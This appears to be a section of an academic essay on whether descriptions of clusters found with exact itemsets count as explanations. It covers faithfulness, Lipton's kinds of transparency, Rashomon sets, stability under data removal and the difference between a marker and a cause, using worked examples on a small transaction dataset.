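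Part of Rudin's argument doesn't apply to clustering. Rudin holds that on structured data with meaningful features, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones. One example is a three-rule model that predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does. Clustering has no correct answers to measure accuracy against, and insisting on simple descriptions can make the clusters less compact, as the results on threshold trees show. The case for itemsets therefore has to rest on faithfulness rather than on the hope that simple descriptions won't make the clusters worse.

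### Does a description explain membership?

Starosta, Wierzchoń and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rough Sets for Explainability of Spectral Graph Clustering* that describing a cluster does not explain it. They write that there is "a big difference" between listing a cluster's most frequent words and explaining the cluster, which for them requires justifying why each document belongs to it.

Their concern comes from spectral clustering, which gives each document coordinates that are calculated from a graph of similarities and have no obvious relation to its words. An earlier paper, *Explainable Graph Spectral Clustering of Text Documents* (2023), notes that people who need an explainable algorithm are usually advised to avoid spectral clustering. Starosta and colleagues address this by translating the method into a space with one dimension per word. A document then belongs to a cluster because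 of its cosine similarity to the centroid, a measure that is high when two texts use the same words in similar proportions. The translation is approximate for the standard spectral methods.

The objection applies fully to any description added after clustering, such as CobwebTM's frequent topic words or Cluster-Explorer's rules. The topic words played no direct part in placing the documents, so they can't be the reason for the placement. The objection doesn't apply to exact itemsets, because the description determines which objects belong to the cluster. By Starosta and colleagues' own standard, an exact itemset is a stricter explanation than theirs because it involves no approximation.

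The method of Guilbert and colleagues, which uses itemsets to choose among ready-made clusters, is an intermediate case. The itemset "Europe" helps explain why its cluster was chosen, but not why São Tomé is in it.

Closed itemsets contain some items that aren't needed to determine membership. An analyst explaining membership should therefore also report the minimal generators, such as {B, E} and {B, G} for t5 and t6, and state that neither is the only reason.

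### What "interpretable" can mean

Hu and colleagues point out that physicians mostly want to know which characteristics suggest a disease, while data scientists want to explain why each patient was placed in a given group. An itemset directly explains the placement, but whether its items suggest a disease depends on how the group relates to that disease.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, concludes from such differences that "interpretability" doesn't name a single property, and that claims about it can have "a quasi-scientific character". Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a partition into itemsets does better on some than on others.

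| Kind of transparency | What it requires | A partition into exact itemsets |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time | Yes for a few short descriptions, but not for the search that selected them |
| Decomposability | Every input and every part has an intuitive meaning | Only if the items mean something to the reader |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand how the algorithm behaves, for example whether it finds a unique solution | The solver can prove that its partition is the best, but another may be equally good |

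Lipton also argues that rules are not inherently interpretable, since a long enough list of them can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Thirty clusters with 13 items in each description would give the reader 390 conditions. Rudin, who favours short models, cites an old estimate that people can handle about seven things at once. Hu and colleagues want explanations to be both simple and exclusive to one cluster. Exact covers guarantee that no object in the data falls under two descriptions, but they don't limit the descriptions' length.

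Lipton's discussion of European rules on automated decisions suggests a more practical test: a useful explanation should consist of claims that could be false and that people can contest to get the decision changed. The description "has no credit history" easily passes this test. But an applicant who accepts that the record is accurate may still object to being grouped by credit history at all, and the description doesn't justify that grouping.

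### Why this partition

The first transaction in the small dataset, t1, belongs to a different cluster in each of the three partitions with K = 3. Depending on the partition, its cluster is described as "has A", "has B" or "has A, B and D". All three descriptions are true and exact, so none of them explains why the program chose one partition over the others.

The score and the constraints explain why the method produced this clustering rather than another. For example, the clustering has "the greatest total length with at least two members per cluster". This reason is more precise than any available for k-means when its result depends on a random start, but it may not satisfy a patient or an applicant, who has no reason to care about total length.

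Research on prediction has a similar problem. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. According to *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), many different models predict about equally well, and no single one is the best explanation of the data. Users can choose the one that is fairest, easiest to calculate or closest to what experts believe. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, add that such preferences are often hard to write into a score beforehand. Their algorithm approximates the set for small decision trees with far less time and memory than earlier methods, and it regularly finds almost all of it.

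*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) is closer to conceptual clustering. It starts from a list of candidate rules, which may come from itemset mining, and either lists every set of rules whose score is good enough or samples those sets at random. An analyst could treat partitions the same way, as long as there aren't too many to list.

The alternatives are most useful when the analyst looks for what they have in common. Starosta and colleagues run several clustering algorithms and treat objects that always stay together as the core of a cluster, and the rest as its boundary. Applied to the three partitions of the small dataset, this gives three cores:

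| Core | Exact description | Members |
|---|---|---|
| t2, t3, t4 | {A, E} | 3 |
| t5, t6 | {B, E, G} | 2 |
| t7, t8, t9, t10 | {C, E} | 4 |

No partition with K = 3 splits any of these cores, although the one with {E} merges all three. Only t1 and t11 move between groups. Reporting the cores would show that most of the grouping doesn't depend on which of the three partitions is chosen, but that the placement of t1 depends on it entirely. This seems a better answer to "why this partition?" than defending one score.

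### New objects

Even if every existing object fits exactly one description, a new object may fit several or none. The eight items in the small dataset allow 256 combinations, including the empty one. Under the descriptions {A}, {C} and {B, E, G}, 120 of these combinations fit exactly one description, 80 fit at least two and 56 fit none. Many of the combinations may never occur in practice, so the share of real objects that fit several descriptions or none could be much lower, but the eleven transactions alone aren't enough to determine how much lower.

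The analyst could test the descriptions in order, for example starting with {B, E, G}. Every object then gets at most one cluster, but the test for the second cluster changes from "has C" to "has C but not all of B, E and G". The analyst could instead add the new object and solve again, but a single new object can rule out the partition already published. For example, after adding a transaction with B, C, E and G, which fits both {C} and {B, E, G}, the only partition with K = 3 is the one described by {A, B, D}, {C, F, G, H} and {E}.

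Michalski and Stepp's program produces descriptions that don't overlap, even on unseen objects, but some objects may fit none of them. In the example with five animals, 38 of the 48 possible animals fit neither of the most specific descriptions, whereas the two temperature conditions divide all 48 between them.

Itemsets can also divide all possible objects when each cluster has a different value of one variable. Every tic-tac-toe board has a cross, a nought or nothing in the top-left square, so three single-item descriptions would divide all possible boards. An analyst who expects new objects should prefer such a partition, if one exists, even if its score is somewhat worse.

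Gaps and overlaps between descriptions are somewhat useful as warnings, which k-means doesn't give. If an object fits no description, or fits two, the original data gave no basis for placing it, and it is better to know this than to receive a label that implies certainty.

### True but nearly empty

"Has E" is an exact description of nine of the eleven transactions, but a reader learns very little from it. Someone who knows the whole dataset would already expect a transaction to have E, since 82 per cent do. Learning that a transaction is in this cluster also barely changes what they would expect about the other common items.

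| Item | Share of all transactions | Share of the cluster with {E} |
|---|---|---|
| E | 82% | 100% |
| G | 64% | 67% |
| C | 45% | 44% |
| A | 36% | 33% |

Standard measures don't always reveal the problem. Kuznetsov and Makhalova (2016), in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts*, survey ways to rank closed itemsets. One of them, separation, counts the "yes" cells that lie in either the rows of the cluster's members or the columns of its items, and gives the share that lie in both. Separation is 9/27 for {E} and 4/12 for {A}, both equal to one third.

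Limiting the size of clusters works better on this dataset. Ouali and colleagues let the analyst set a maximum support as well as a minimum. A maximum of five members removes {E} and leaves the other two partitions. But the right limit will differ from one dataset to another, and a large cluster can be informative.

A short description can still be informative. "Has feathers" is a single item, but a reader who knows about birds can infer a great deal from it. Because {E} is closed, it also tells the reader that the nine transactions have nothing else in common. A centroid for the same cluster would have seven non-zero averages, which could easily suggest that the transactions share more than they do.

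### Items that mean something

People can understand a symbolic description only if they understand the items in it. Suppose a program groups photographs and describes one cluster as "pixel 4,112 dark and pixel 4,113 dark". This description may be exact, and a computer can check it immediately, but a person learns nothing from it about what the photographs show. Describing a cluster of text embeddings as "dimension 212 above 0.3" has the same problem.

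Lipton's requirement of decomposability rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs. Hu and colleagues observe that the features of images, networks and sequences often lack a clear meaning. For images and text, some researchers therefore show a typical example of each cluster instead of a rule. A typical photograph is easy to understand, but it doesn't define the cluster's boundary.

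Guilbert and colleagues allow two sets of attributes, one for forming the clusters and one for describing them. In their example, a program could group molecules by how they react with test compounds and describe each group by features of the molecules' structure. Chemists can read these descriptions, but the descriptions lack the main advantage of an exact itemset, which is that it determines which molecules belong to the cluster.

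Turning the data into meaningful items before clustering can keep that advantage. A person or another program could tag each photograph with "has stripes" or "is outdoors", and the itemsets would use these tags. The clusters would be exact with respect to the tags, but the tags might be wrong. If each tag is correct 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all five tags in a five-item description are correct for only about 77 per cent of photographs. Tagging moves the errors from the match between description and cluster to the match between tags and photographs, so checking the descriptions against the tagged data won't find them.

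The problem is much smaller for forms, medical records and product configurations, because people chose and named the attributes. Most datasets in the experiments on itemset partitions are of this kind.

### Small changes in the data

An exact solver should return an equally good partition each time it runs on the same data, whereas the heuristic methods' results varied over 100 runs. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) distinguish reproducibility, which is agreement between runs on the same data, from stability, which is how little the results change when the data or the algorithm change slightly. Exact optimisation guarantees at most reproducibility, and ties between equally good partitions can prevent even that.

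The small dataset shows how much the two can differ. The table gives the partition with the greatest total length for K = 3 after one transaction is removed.

| Removed | Best partition for K = 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | {A, B, D}, {C, F, G, H}, {E} |
| t1 | {G}, {A, E, F}, {C, E, H} or {C, H}, {A, E, F}, {E, G} |
| t11 | {A}, {B, E, G}, {C, E} |
| Any other transaction | {A, B, D}, {C, F, G, H}, {E} |

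Nine of the eleven removals leave the descriptions unchanged, while the other two replace most or all of them. Removing t1 also makes a partition with K = 2 possible. The two transactions whose removal changes the descriptions are the unusual ones, which is awkward because unusual records are often the ones that contain mistakes.

Kuznetsov and Makhalova describe a way to measure how much a single closed itemset depends on particular objects. The stability of P is the share of subsets of its cover that still have exactly P as their shared items:

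stability(P) = |{T ⊆ cover(P) : shared(T) = P}| / 2^support(P).

A description's stability is the probability that it stays the same if each member of its group has a 50 per cent chance of being removed. A related measure, robustness, allows any other chance of removal. According to *On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures* (2015), a highly stable description probably reflects the phenomenon under study rather than a quirk of the dataset.

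| Description | Members | Stability | Chance of staying the same if each member has a 10% chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| {E} | 9 | 0.84 | 99.9% |
| {B, E, G} | 2 | 0.75 | 99.0% |
| {A, B, D} | 1 | 0.50 | 90.0% |
| {C, F, G, H} | 1 | 0.50 | 90.0% |
| {A} | 4 | 0.44 | 89.9% |
| {B} | 3 | 0.38 | 89.1% |
| {A, E} | 3 | 0.38 | 89.1% |
| {C} | 5 | 0.28 | 88.2% |

The description {C} is fragile because it depends on t11. Without that transaction, every remaining member also has E, so the description becomes {C, E}. If each transaction has a 10 per cent chance of being removed, there is about a 79 per cent chance that all three descriptions in the partition {A}, {C} and {B, E, G} stay the same.

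Analysts can use such scores to warn readers about fragile descriptions, but stability alone isn't a good reason to choose a description. In the table, {E} has the highest score but is the least informative description. Kuznetsov and Makhalova also report that exact stability is very hard to compute on large data, where the values tend to be close to 1, and that interesting concepts with few objects usually score low. The score also applies to only one description at a time. A different partition may become the best even if every description in the current one stays the same.

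Neither Ouali and colleagues nor Ben Hassine and Jabbour report how removing some transactions would change their clusters. Ben Hassine and Jabbour do report stability scores, but they compute them by removing an item from a description while keeping the data fixed.

Gan and colleagues ran the closest large study, testing popular methods on many datasets with random subsets of the data and added noise. For clustering, they included k-means, hierarchical and spectral methods and treated the grouping itself as the interpretation. Across all the tasks they studied, interpretations were often unstable, and no method was consistently the most stable. In the prediction tasks, more accurate models did not give more stable interpretations. Gan and colleagues excluded rule-based explanations, so their results are only indirect evidence about itemsets, but they are still a good reason not to assume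 that readable output is reliable.

The choice of numeric bands can also change the groups. For six people aged 21, 23, 25, 60, 64 and 68, a boundary anywhere between 26 and 60 gives the same two groups, but a boundary at 24 puts the 25-year-old with the three oldest. The second division is just as exact and "24 or over" is just as easy to read, so a reader can't tell from the description that the boundary splits a natural group. Moving each boundary a little and solving again would show this, and takes little computation on small data.

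### Shared attributes and causes

Rudin notes that an "explanation" in machine learning usually concerns how a model works, not how the world works. An exact itemset fully explains membership in the model's clusters, so it is tempting to read it as an explanation of the world too.

Lipton retells the case of a model that was trained to predict which patients with pneumonia would die and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. A cluster described as "asthma, survived" could lead doctors to the same mistake, even though the description would be true of all its members.

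Many uses of a description don't require it to identify causes. The black discolouration that identified charcoal rot in Fisher's soybean data is an effect of the disease, but it is an excellent sign for recognising the disease. A farmer would go wrong only by treating the discolouration and expecting the plant to recover. Lipton also allows that associations can suggest hypotheses to test by experiment, and a short conjunction of named attributes is a convenient way to state one.

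The difference between a marker and a cause matters most when the people in the clusters can change their own attributes. In Lipton's example, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. If a lender publishes the description "low debt ratio, no late payments", some applicants will be able to meet it without becoming more likely to repay. The lender could still use the description to determine perfectly who belongs to the cluster, but could infer less and less about a borrower from membership.
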